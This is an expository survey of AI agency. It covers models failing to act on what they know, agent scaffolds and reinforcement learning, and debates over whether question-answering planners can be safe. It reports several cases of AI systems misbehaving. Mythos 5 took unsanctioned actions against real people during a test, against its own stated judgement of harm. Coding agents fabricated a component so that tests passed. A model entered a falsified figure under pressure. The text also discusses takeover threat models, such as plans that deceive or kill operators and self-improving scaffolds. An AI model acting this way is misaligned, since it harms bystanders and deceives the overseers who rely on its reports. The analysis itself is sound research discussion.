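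The gap was more serious in the fast systems. All 14 fast systems with more than 50% accuracy got the facts right and the action wrong in the same 141 situations. No such overlap would be expected by chance, so these errors were not random. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141 situations. In another test, the researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong fast systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases.

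### Combining facts and choosing a sub-goal

A system that answers every question correctly may still lack a fact that nobody asked about. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the questions covered everything relevant. Each situation had four numbered rules, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition was true. For example, the first two rules might be to turn off the stove if it is on, and otherwise to close the window if it is open.

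JEV, a commercial fast system, answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when it received only a list of the facts. Its accuracy was much lower when it had to choose an action based on the full record of events, but a summary of the relevant facts removed almost all of the difference.

| What JEV received | Right action |
|---|---|
| Record of events | 79.1% |
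| Record plus an irrelevant summary | 75.1% |
| Record plus a summary made from JEV's own answers | 96.8% |
| Record plus a correct summary | 97.4% |
| List of facts only | 100% |

The summary made from JEV's own answers contained only information that JEV could already report. The system could find the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. A short program that applied the rules to JEV's answers did even better, at 99.6%.

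GPT-6.1 was right 92.8% of the time when working from the record of events. Most of its 86 errors involved misreading facts rather than failing to combine them, since it had all four relevant facts right in only 26. Giving it a summary of its own answers hardly helped, because the summary repeated its misreadings. Reasoning before acting seems to have nearly removed the problem of combining facts.

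In the more open-ended household tasks, JEV often lacked the right sub-goal. For example, an agent that is holding a warm apple and has to put a chilled one on the table should go to the fridge next. Li and colleagues tested JEV in 644 situations, and it chose correctly 71.6% of the time without help. Supplying all the relevant facts raised this by 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. In 41% of its original errors, JEV had the facts right but named the wrong sub-goal when asked separately, which shows a lack of planning skill. Only another 37% were clear cases of a knowing-doing gap, because JEV named the right sub-goal too and still chose an action that didn't serve it.

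Telling GPT-6.1 the sub-goal made hardly any difference; it chose correctly 95.3% of the time without help. When the researchers asked it to name the sub-goal, its answer matched their label in only 35% of situations. So a system can also act well without being able to state its plan in the terms a tester expects. A test that relied on asking for sub-goals would have badly underestimated GPT-6.1.

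### Judging conduct and engaging in it

Models can also act against their own judgement of what is right. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested small open models on 248 scenarios that put someone under pressure to break a moral rule. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room is 38 minutes, but an average below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When the researcher asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct which option Dana should choose, it consistently answered that she should report the true figure. When the prompt instead began "You are Dana", the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

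About one time in five, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged to be wrong. This figure covers only the scenarios that passed the study's screening. The method could explain part of this, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared each scenario with a version that removed the pressure, and found that the model acted against its judgment less often in those versions.

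When the model reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back toward its judgement. This is not always an improvement, because reasoning moved OLMo-3 toward following a written rule even when doing so would harm somebody who was absent.

The gap also depended on how developers trained the models after the initial training on text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another developer's Tulu 3 start from the same underlying model, but the test detected the gap only in Meta's version. Since both versions learned from the same initial text, a lack of moral knowledge in that text is unlikely to explain the difference.

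The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar conflict in a much more capable model. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The model had more freedom than usual, because testers can turn off built-in filters that block dangerous behaviour. AISI notes that the public does not get access to models under such conditions.

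Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often engaged in the conduct even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

While acting, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were only part of a simulation. If it believed this, it was not acting against its judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for this conclusion were invalid. It could have believed the conclusion anyway, but they recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

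Mythos 5 was goal-directed in this case, since it went to great lengths for its task. Whatever it believed while acting, its actions did not follow the judgement about harm that it gave when asked. A high score on questions about right and wrong would therefore have been misleading evidence of what it would do as an agent.

### Why knowledge goes unused

Researchers can distinguish four explanations by changing the task and seeing what closes the gap.

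| Explanation | What should help | Example that fits well |
|---|---|---|
| A skill is missing | Teaching the skill or supplying the step | JEV naming the wrong sub-goal |
| The system makes little effort | Encouragement, or rewards for persistence | Gemini 1.5 Pro measuring each block once |
| It fails to combine what it knows | A summary of the facts in one place | JEV applying numbered rules |
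| It behaves differently in different settings | Training on action as well as on judgement | OLMo-3 entering the false figure |

A defender of the sufficiency claim will prefer the first explanation, because choosing sub-goals, combining facts and keeping to a goal are all skills, and a system without them is not fully competent. Duncan's findings support this view for people, and Li and colleagues' results partly support it for machines, since GPT-6.1 acted on its knowledge far more reliably than JEV. But if every failure to act counts as a lack of competence, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, researchers have to measure competence separately from action, as Everitt and colleagues tried to do.

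Their experiment with prompts is evidence that effort matters too. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when they told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Neither prompt taught it anything about blocks, so it must have had some ability it wasn't using. But much of the gap remained even with encouragement. "Effort" may also be a misleading word for a machine that doesn't get tired, since a trained preference for short answers would have the same effect.

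Much of what went wrong in the fast systems came from failing to combine facts, which a model can largely avoid by writing out its reasoning. That failure can't explain Gemma2 27B's choices, because the model had already combined the facts and written down which button to press. Those choices also seem to conflict with the grid-world results, in which inserting a single sentence could change the move. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answers, so its answers depend heavily on its reasoning. Gemma2's developers had not trained it this way for the button game, and its preference for familiar buttons outweighed its own calculation. Schmied and colleagues' success with further training fits this explanation.

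Differences between settings best explain the moral cases. A question about what Dana should do resembles the many texts in which people give advice, while an instruction to be Dana elicits whatever the model has learned to do under pressure. Training can change one response without changing the other, as the two versions of Llama suggest. This gap may not close as models become more capable, because it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, which was already among the most capable models.

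The sufficiency claim is therefore false even in its narrow form, but it is becoming closer to true for ordinary tasks. If a recent reasoning model has a goal, the means to act and the relevant knowledge, it will usually take a sensible next step. It is much less certain that the model will refrain from doing what it judges it ought not to do. In all these experiments, a person or a program supplied the task and asked for each action, so none of them tested whether a competent model would begin to pursue something by itself, the ability that Laplane and Dubois's patients had lost.

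## What turns a question-answering model into an agent

Anyone who wants a model to finish jobs unattended has to automate asking it for each action, and the software for this can be very simple. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the resulting system as a language model plus a harness, the book's word for the scaffold. How much of the agency comes from the harness depends partly on how developers trained the model.

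### From one answer to a finished task

Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a chat window. The model suggests a change, and the programmer makes it, runs the program again and pastes in the next error. A builder can replace the programmer's part in this exchange with six additions:

1. A standing goal, such as "make the tests pass", which the scaffold includes in every call to the model.
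2. A loop that calls the model again after each reply.
3. A memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends it a record of what has happened so far.
4. Tools, which turn some replies into actions. If the model writes a command in the agreed format, the scaffold runs it.
5. Feedback, which means that the scaffold adds the result of each action to the record.
6. A stopping rule, which ends the loop when the model writes a particular command or runs out of time or steps.

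Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe this loop mathematically. At step $t$, the model receives the record so far, $h_t$, and gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The scaffold runs the chosen action, then adds both the action and the resulting observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the output of a command:

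$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The standing goal is just the task description at the start of the record. The record grows with each step, but the model's parameters stay the same.

This kind of memory uses a lot of computing power. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 50,000 tokens, and all fifty calls together send 1,275,000. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows this effect. In October 2026, the average request from accounts that behaved like agents contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from accounts that behaved like people.

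### Repairing one failing test

Suppose a library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late. A book due on the 10th comes back on the 13th, so the fine should be 60 cents, but the library's software charges 80. A programmer tells an agent to make all the software's tests pass without changing them.

| Turn | What the model writes | What the scaffold returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to run the tests | The fine test fails: expected 60, got 80 |
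| 2 | A command to open the file that counts days | Code that counts both the first day and the last |
| 3 | An edit that stops counting the first day | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | A command to run the tests | The fine test passes, but the loan-length test fails: expected 3 days, got 2 |
| 5 | An edit that restores the old count and subtracts one day only when calculating fines | Confirmation of the edit |
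| 6 | A command to run the tests | All tests pass |
| 7 | The command that ends the job | Nothing, because the loop stops |

The programmer provides the goal, and the scaffold preserves it. The model makes the plan and chooses each command, and the scaffold runs the commands. When there is a mistake, the tests detect it, the scaffold reports it, and the model works out what to do instead.

Without the memory, this job might never end. If the model received only the goal, the code and the latest test result, it could respond to turn 4 by counting the first day again. The fine test would then fail, the model would remove the day again, and the cycle would repeat, as it did for the traveller who shuttled between two junctions. Without the feedback, the model would probably stop after turn 3 and leave the library with a new fault.

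Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that on real software tasks, a model's odds of success were roughly twice as high when it ran tests after its last edit. If the chance of success was 80% without such a check, doubled odds would make it 89%. The check may not cause all of this difference, because a model with a promising solution may be more likely to test it. Agents that failed typically kept working rather than giving up early, and the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

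A loop meant to make tests pass can also end with passing tests but no working program. When some agents in the same study could not download a software component, they fabricated one. The tests passed on each agent's own copy of the system but failed on a clean copy. The programmer wanted working software, but the feedback in the loop measured only whether the tests passed.

### Sharing the parts of an agent

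Owen Cotton-Barratt and others divide agency into four parts that separate systems can supply. Goals are what an agent tries to achieve. Implementation capacity is the ability to act, situational awareness is understanding the relevant circumstances, and planning capacity is the ability to choose effective actions given the other three. In the library example, the programmer supplies the goal, the tools supply implementation capacity and the model supplies planning. Situational awareness comes partly from the model, which has learned how programs generally work, and partly from the record, which contains the facts about this program.

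People divided agency this way long before language models existed. Suppose a chain of bakeries wants higher profits and hires a consultancy. The consultants study the accounts, interview the staff and recommend closing a shop, but only the chain can close it.

| Arrangement | Has the goal | Understands the situation | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baker working alone | Baker | Baker | Baker | Baker |
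| A chain that asks a chat model for ideas | Chain | Chain | Model | Chain |
| A chain that hires consultants | Chain | Consultants | Consultants | Chain |
| The executor of a will | The person who died | Executor | Executor | Executor |

Some information gets lost between the chain and the consultants. The consultants may recommend closing a shop that loses money without learning that its ovens supply three other shops. The chain may have asked for "higher profits" without mentioning that it would never dismiss its oldest employees. By the time customers complain, the consultants have left, so nobody who understands the plan is there to correct it. The consultants may also have aims of their own, such as winning another contract.

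Situational awareness is particularly hard to separate from the other parts. Which facts are worth learning depends on the goal and on the plans under consideration, and learning them often takes action. A baker who wonders whether customers would pay more can raise one price for a week, while consultants would need permission to do so. The division also has advantages, because the chain can reject the consultants' plan, ask for another or hire someone else. A scaffold reduces some of the losses by returning results to the planner within seconds, but it cannot pass on a preference that nobody has written down.

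### What the scaffold adds

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs for the scaffold: presenting observations, assembling the record the model receives, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking the work. Researchers can measure how much these jobs matter by replacing the scaffold while keeping the model the same.

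A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. On a related test, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

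Dan and colleagues found much smaller differences for the strongest of three newer models. They corrected or removed faulty tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, leaving 642 tasks, then ran each model in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 |
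|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43 to 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41 to 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21 to 32 |

Across all these runs, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the task itself 32%. But the first two models solved nearly every task, so a better scaffold could improve their results very little. Inkling, the weakest model, solved 11 more of the 51 hard tasks with one scaffold than with another. A scaffold probably matters most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do.

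All three scaffolds also contain a loop, tools and feedback. The experiment shows that one good loop is often about as effective as another, but it doesn't show that a model could do as well without one. Sometimes the choice of loop mainly affected how many tokens the model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

Other tests are more sensitive to the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.151 for a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

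Scaffolds can change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude Code, the model got 3% of its answers by looking at a picture of a graph, compared with 31% in the other scaffold. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

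More capable models need less help from the scaffold. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. But a more capable model can also gain more from the same addition to its scaffold. In another game, files for keeping notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as an older model's.

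### What training adds

Using a scaffold to repeat a model's goal does not by itmake the model good at recovering from mistakes. Developers increasingly teach this skill through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. The model attempts a whole task in a loop, an automatic check determines whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

Golubev and colleagues trained a model to repair software in this way. It attempted each problem ten times. An attempt earned 1 if the final program passed its tests and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty if it took too many steps. The training then compared each attempt with the other nine:

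$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation} + \delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the ten attempts succeed and none is too long. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of about 2 and each failure about −0.5. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in useless steps of a successful attempt. Over thousands of problems, habits that often lead to success should still be reinforced more than habits that don't. If all ten attempts get the same reward, the training discards them because there is nothing to compare.

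The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved only 11.4% of a standard set of problems, largely because it wrote commands in the wrong format. Training the model on its own successful attempts raised this to 20.5%. A first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.7%, and a second, with more steps and a longer record, raised it to 39.0%. The rise from 20.5% to 35.7% shows the effect of reinforcement learning most clearly, because the scaffold and the maximum length of the record stayed the same.

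Before training, the model solved 31.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. Afterwards it solved a larger share in a single attempt, so greater consistency does not fully explain the gain. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a similar effect on a smaller model, whose score on software tasks in several programming languages rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

A model keeps what it learns from such training when someone changes the scaffold, and developers want this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes training a model with many kinds of tools and instructions so that its skill would not depend on one scaffold. The model also keeps any persistence it has learned when someone deletes the scaffold.

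### Whether learning to act makes models worse at predicting

Acting and predicting make different demands on a model. Suppose 60% of a café's customers order tea and 40% order coffee. Someone ordering a drink can simply choose tea every time, but someone predicting the next customer's order has to keep both possibilities open. A standard measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower for better predictors. It is calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ that the predictor gave to the $n$ things that actually happened:

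$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity here is about 1.96 for a predictor that assigns tea a 60% probability and about 3.42 for one that assigns it 95%, although both assign tea the higher probability.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) showed that something like this happens to language models. Developers had trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo to give answers that people preferred. These versions were worse than the original models at predicting the next token of ordinary text, and even of conversations with assistants. Further training on that text did not remove the difference.

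The researchers suggest that a model has to make its own later text predictable to produce long, coherent answers. When they generated 100 answers to the same question, the answers often contained the same phrases in the same order, as if they followed an outline. The models did this much less before chat training. The researchers think the trade-off between writing such answers and predicting other people's text may be fundamental, but their evidence comes from training for chat, not for long tasks with tools. An agent also mostly needs to predict what a command will do, which is different from predicting what a stranger will write.

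*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) tested this more relevant kind of prediction by training a small model to predict what it would observe after each action in a simulated household. The researchers rewarded one version for matching the true observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third at random.

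| Training | Tasks completed in one attempt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 45.8% |
| Reward for true observations | 37.3% | 57.0% |
| Reward for wrong observations | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Random reward | 30.4% | 52.8% |

The version trained on wrong observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. All the trained versions considered more alternatives before acting and spent much less time repeating themselves, which may explain most of the improvement. The result does not show that an agent can do without a world model, because the training may have changed only the predictions the model wrote down, and even the best version failed at most of the tasks.

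Training a model to act can make it worse at predicting, but the two abilities can also improve together. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training on predictions of this kind raised the model's prediction accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also got better at acting. Its developers found that it tested actions in its reasoning before taking them. Better predictions may not be why it acted better, though, since Che and colleagues' experiment shows that models can get better at acting after such training even when their predictions get worse.

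### Why tools tend to become agents

Many people expected developers to add loops and this kind of training because both are useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that systems confined to giving information will lose out to agents, because agents are worth more to their users and because acting makes a system better at learning and thinking.

The economic argument for agents is that people usually want results rather than advice. A traveller wants directions to the airport only in order to get there. Human approval also becomes a bottleneck as machines get faster. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the model instantaneous would only halve the total time, and removing the person would then eliminate almost all the time that remained.

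People may also eventually make the results worse. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which human players worked with programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes when they intervened. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure toward them to remain.

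The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a program worked a thousand changes ago and fails now. A programmer who can choose each test after seeing the last result can test the halfway version, keep halving the range that contains the fault, and find the responsible change in at most ten tests. A programmer who has to choose all the tests in advance would need to test all 999 versions in between to be sure of finding it. Similarly, an AI system can choose its training examples, its experiments or how long to think.

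Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The economic argument is stronger because it assumes only ordinary competition. The argument about intelligence depends on counting many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. Question-answering models already make such choices, and they still stop after each answer. A system can also choose which test to run next on a faulty program without having any goal about whether the program gets repaired. Language models also learned a great deal from text they did not choose. The argument about intelligence is good evidence that powerful tools will make many internal decisions and benefit from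 experiments, but weaker evidence that they will pursue outcomes in the world.

### The 2012 forecast in late 2026

In 2012, Karnofsky thought that the default picture of future AI should be a tool, which reports a calculation instead of acting on it. This looked right for about a decade, and the first language models that could help with almost anything answered and then stopped. But in the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing those models but thought that Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning them into agents as fast as they could.

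By late 2026, the leading laboratories were building their main models to act. The published results for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* begin with agentic coding, business workflows and agentic scientific research. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's own staff largely replaced ChatGPT with Codex for work.

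OpenRouter's figures show the same change over a single year, but they also show how much the answer depends on what one counts.

| Share from accounts that behave like agents | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 19% | 79% |
| Spending | About a fifth | 54% |
| Requests | Not given | 21% |

Agents accounted for most of the text the models processed, but just over a fifth of requests. One agent job can take a hundred requests, so agents' share of separate jobs is probably smaller still. The figures come from one platform, OpenRouter, which is popular with developers and infers which accounts are agents from signs such as how often they use tools. A person may be closely supervising some of these accounts.

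Karnofsky's forecast of what developers would aim for had proved wrong by 2026, for the economic reasons Gwern gave. Karnofsky's point about design has held up better, since programmers can still separate working out an action from carrying it out. The same model can answer a question in a chat window and repair software in a loop. But the separation is less complete than in the route planner, because developers now also train the model for the loop.

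### Whether adding a loop could cause a sudden jump

Language models became good at planning before they became good at acting, which worried some people. They had expected early agents to plan poorly and improve gradually, giving everyone time to learn from the weak ones. In an online post from around 2024, one writer called this gap between planning and acting a "planning overhang". The first machine with a dangerous goal would not need to be a good planner, because it could consult an existing one.

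The name comes from "hardware overhang", the idea that a new program could improve very suddenly if powerful computers were already available. Something similar could happen with planning. In the example of the construction project with 50 obstacles, a system that recovered from 90% of them finished almost no projects, while one that recovered from 99% finished most. If people add a loop only once the system has reached 99%, a capable agent appears all at once.

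The writer therefore suggested that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners. In a later addition, they argued that raising planning from below human level to human level helps AI agents more than people, because people can already plan that well. This advice depends on the two kinds of work being separate, but training an agent on long tasks also makes it a better planner. Speeding up work on agents would also leave less time to make them safe.

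Later evidence only partly supports the argument. People began putting loops around models in 2023, without waiting for the models to get good at long tasks. Adding a loop also did not bring out all of a model's ability at once. Golubev and colleagues' model started at 11.4% inside a scaffold and reached 39.0% only after training. The knowing-doing gap is another obstacle, since a model that plans well may still not follow its plan.

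Performance does sometimes jump suddenly on particular tasks. A hand-built harness let Opus 4.6 nearly master one of the ARC Prize Foundation's games, though a harness made no difference on another. A single training project can also produce an increase like the one from 11.4% to 39.0%, which is fast by the standards of most institutions. Anyone can build a new loop around an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. OpenRouter reports that such models processed 73% of the tokens on its platform in the week of November 9, 2026.

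Most of this overhang has probably gone for the leading models, because their developers already train and test them as agents. A large overhang could build up again if developers had a much better planner but only let it answer questions. The jump would then come when somebody connected the planner to tools, with or without the developers' agreement.

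## Whether a system that only answers can be both powerful and safe

Several researchers think that keeping a powerful planner away from tools would improve safety much less than people expect, because a plan that can change the world is dangerous whoever carries it out. Their argument doesn't depend on whether good planners want things, which Soares and Christiano disagreed about.

### The argument that plans are dangerous

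Rob Bensinger gives the briefest version of the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012 under an earlier name. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. If all we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical aim, such as running simulations of whole human brains at high speed, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

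Achieving an aim that difficult usually takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes gathering resources and removing threats. People are a potential threat because they might build a rival AI, and their bodies, food and air are materials the plan could use.

Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) applies the same idea to an oracle, in a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. The builders of the oracle have made it as honest and easy to interpret as they can, and someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

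1. Almost none of the possible plans for curing cancer would work.
2. Most of those that would work involve gaining power or resources, because these help with almost anything difficult.
3. Most ways of gaining power would harm people. Human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them has to meet many more conditions than one that only gains power.
4. A search for plans that work does not favour the few that also respect human values.
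5. The oracle will therefore probably recommend a harmful plan, even if it has no goal of its own and never acts.

The obvious response is to read each plan and reject it if it looks harmful. Arnold doubts that people could always recognize a harmful plan, and adds that they would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

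The same inspection can give excellent protection or almost none, depending on what proportion of the plans are harmless. Suppose inspectors approve every harmless plan and mistakenly approve 1% of the harmful ones. If half of 1,000 plans are harmless, the inspectors approve 500 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones, so an approved plan is harmless 99% of the time. If only one plan in 1,000 is harmless, they approve that one and about 10 harmful ones, so an approved plan is harmless only 9% of the time.

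### Plans do not come from a lottery

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people usually know more about a plan than just that it would work. A language model learns from text that people wrote, including thousands of research proposals, so a plan it writes for curing cancer is likely to involve laboratories and clinical trials. Critics of Bensinger's argument have added that evolution, a blind search, also produced human intelligence, and that human plans don't look as if they were picked at random.

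Bensinger replies that a system doesn't have to be like a person to imitate people, just as a weather model doesn't have to be like a cloud. He expects that if imitation ever produced a system that could simulate whole brains, its methods would be alien. This worry is reasonable for aims far beyond anything people have done, because the system would have no human plans to copy, but it is weaker for a plan that resembles existing medical research.

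People can also restrict the search, for example by asking for a plan that uses only certain laboratories, a fixed budget and published methods. Chess programs show that restrictions can work, as Richard Ngo pointed out in reply to Arnold. If we replace "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the argument has the same form, but its conclusion is false, because chess programs search for winning moves and don't try to gain power.

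Ngo's list of substitute tasks runs from playing chess, through writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. He conceded that the argument may be right about the galaxy, but asked why it should also apply to curing cancer. One commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis but probably couldn't start a billion-dollar company. Ngo found this reasonable, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times it.

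Another reply was that chess is safe because programmers can describe every legal move, which nobody can do for medicine. A third reply was that a powerful enough AI, told to beat a grandmaster by any means, might drug the grandmaster. Ngo answered that he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, not the most powerful one imaginable.

His objection shows that the argument is incomplete, because neither Bensinger nor Arnold explains which tasks are too hard and too entangled with the world for a restricted search. Bensinger doesn't think safe planning is impossible, though. He concludes that people need machinery that searches a much narrower set of plans and is still powerful enough to be useful, and he thinks nobody knows how to build it.

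### Ngo and Yudkowsky on plans that nobody has executed

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how such a system would choose which plans to write. He argued that if it designs microscopic machines and outputs a DNA sequence, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the sequence goes straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

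He suggested imagining a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but if deceiving the people beside it would lead to more paperclips, its output will deceive them. The danger comes from how effectively the machine selects outputs, whatever mechanism it uses.

Ngo then proposed a planner that receives a goal and a description of a real or imaginary situation, and writes a plan for getting from the situation to the goal. This seemed to him different from a system that tries to achieve goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, although training might not produce one. But anyone could describe the real world to the planner as if it were imaginary, and a plan that would kill its operators in an imaginary world might also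 kill them in the real one.

Nate Soares, the moderator, remarked that the planner would still only be describing plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from something much more frightening. Developers now routinely put loops around their models, so he was right about how small the step is. But a small step can still be a useful place for control, because someone has to take it and can decide not to.

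Ngo also suggested training systems that can give only a short, general description of a plan. Yudkowsky responded that a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" produces a perfectly safe high-level plan, because finding that plan took no work. A plan that people couldn't have thought of themselves must contain the results of difficult reasoning, and he considers the reasoning the dangerous part. Ngo then asked whether training could produce systems that spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

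Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this left out matters of degree. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people executing it don't realise where it leads. He concluded that leaving execution to people raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, and might raise it far enough. Yudkowsky answered that a plan for building nanomachines might contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what they were all for.

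Both are right about some plans. How hard an answer is to find can be very different from how hard it is to check. Yudkowsky himself said that he would be extremely interested in any way to save the world using only mathematical proofs, because a simple program can check every line of a proof, however hard it was to find. A new drug falls in between. Doctors can test it on a few people first, but they may miss rare or delayed effects. The nanomachines are the worst case because if the first full trial goes wrong, there may be no chance to try again.

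### A dangerous answer from a model without a goal

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the online writer Veedrac tells a story about a text-predicting model that seems as harmless as possible. It has no memory between calls and no concept of itself as a real machine, and it can think coherently for only the equivalent of about ten human seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. The owner asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short program.

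The program is a scaffold that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code. The model wrote it because running many attempts in parallel is a good answer to the question. It had no hidden wish to become an agent or to own paperclips.

In the story, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed or placed dozens of orders. Or one call to the model might have suggested tracking the remaining time, and another might have rewritten the program to do so. This might have continued until a growing swarm of programs was improving itself and pursuing paperclips without limit.

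The first half of the story is realistic because models can easily write programs like this, but the second half is speculative because the model has to be clever enough to find each improvement, and each one has to work. One critic, commenting on *Optimality is the tiger*, complained that readers trust such metaphors without examining the ideas behind them. But the story undermines the assumption that a system without goals can only give answers without goals in them. The owner's question included an aim but no limits on how to reach it. The owner was also the only safeguard, and many people who use coding agents no longer read each command before it runs.

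### Answers that change what they describe

Even an answer that contains no plan can affect the world. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will fail this month. If $p$ is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If $p$ is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A forecast of 5% would be accurate, and so would a forecast of 99%. If we write $f(p)$ for the chance of failure once people have read the forecast, both satisfy

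$$f(p) = p.$$

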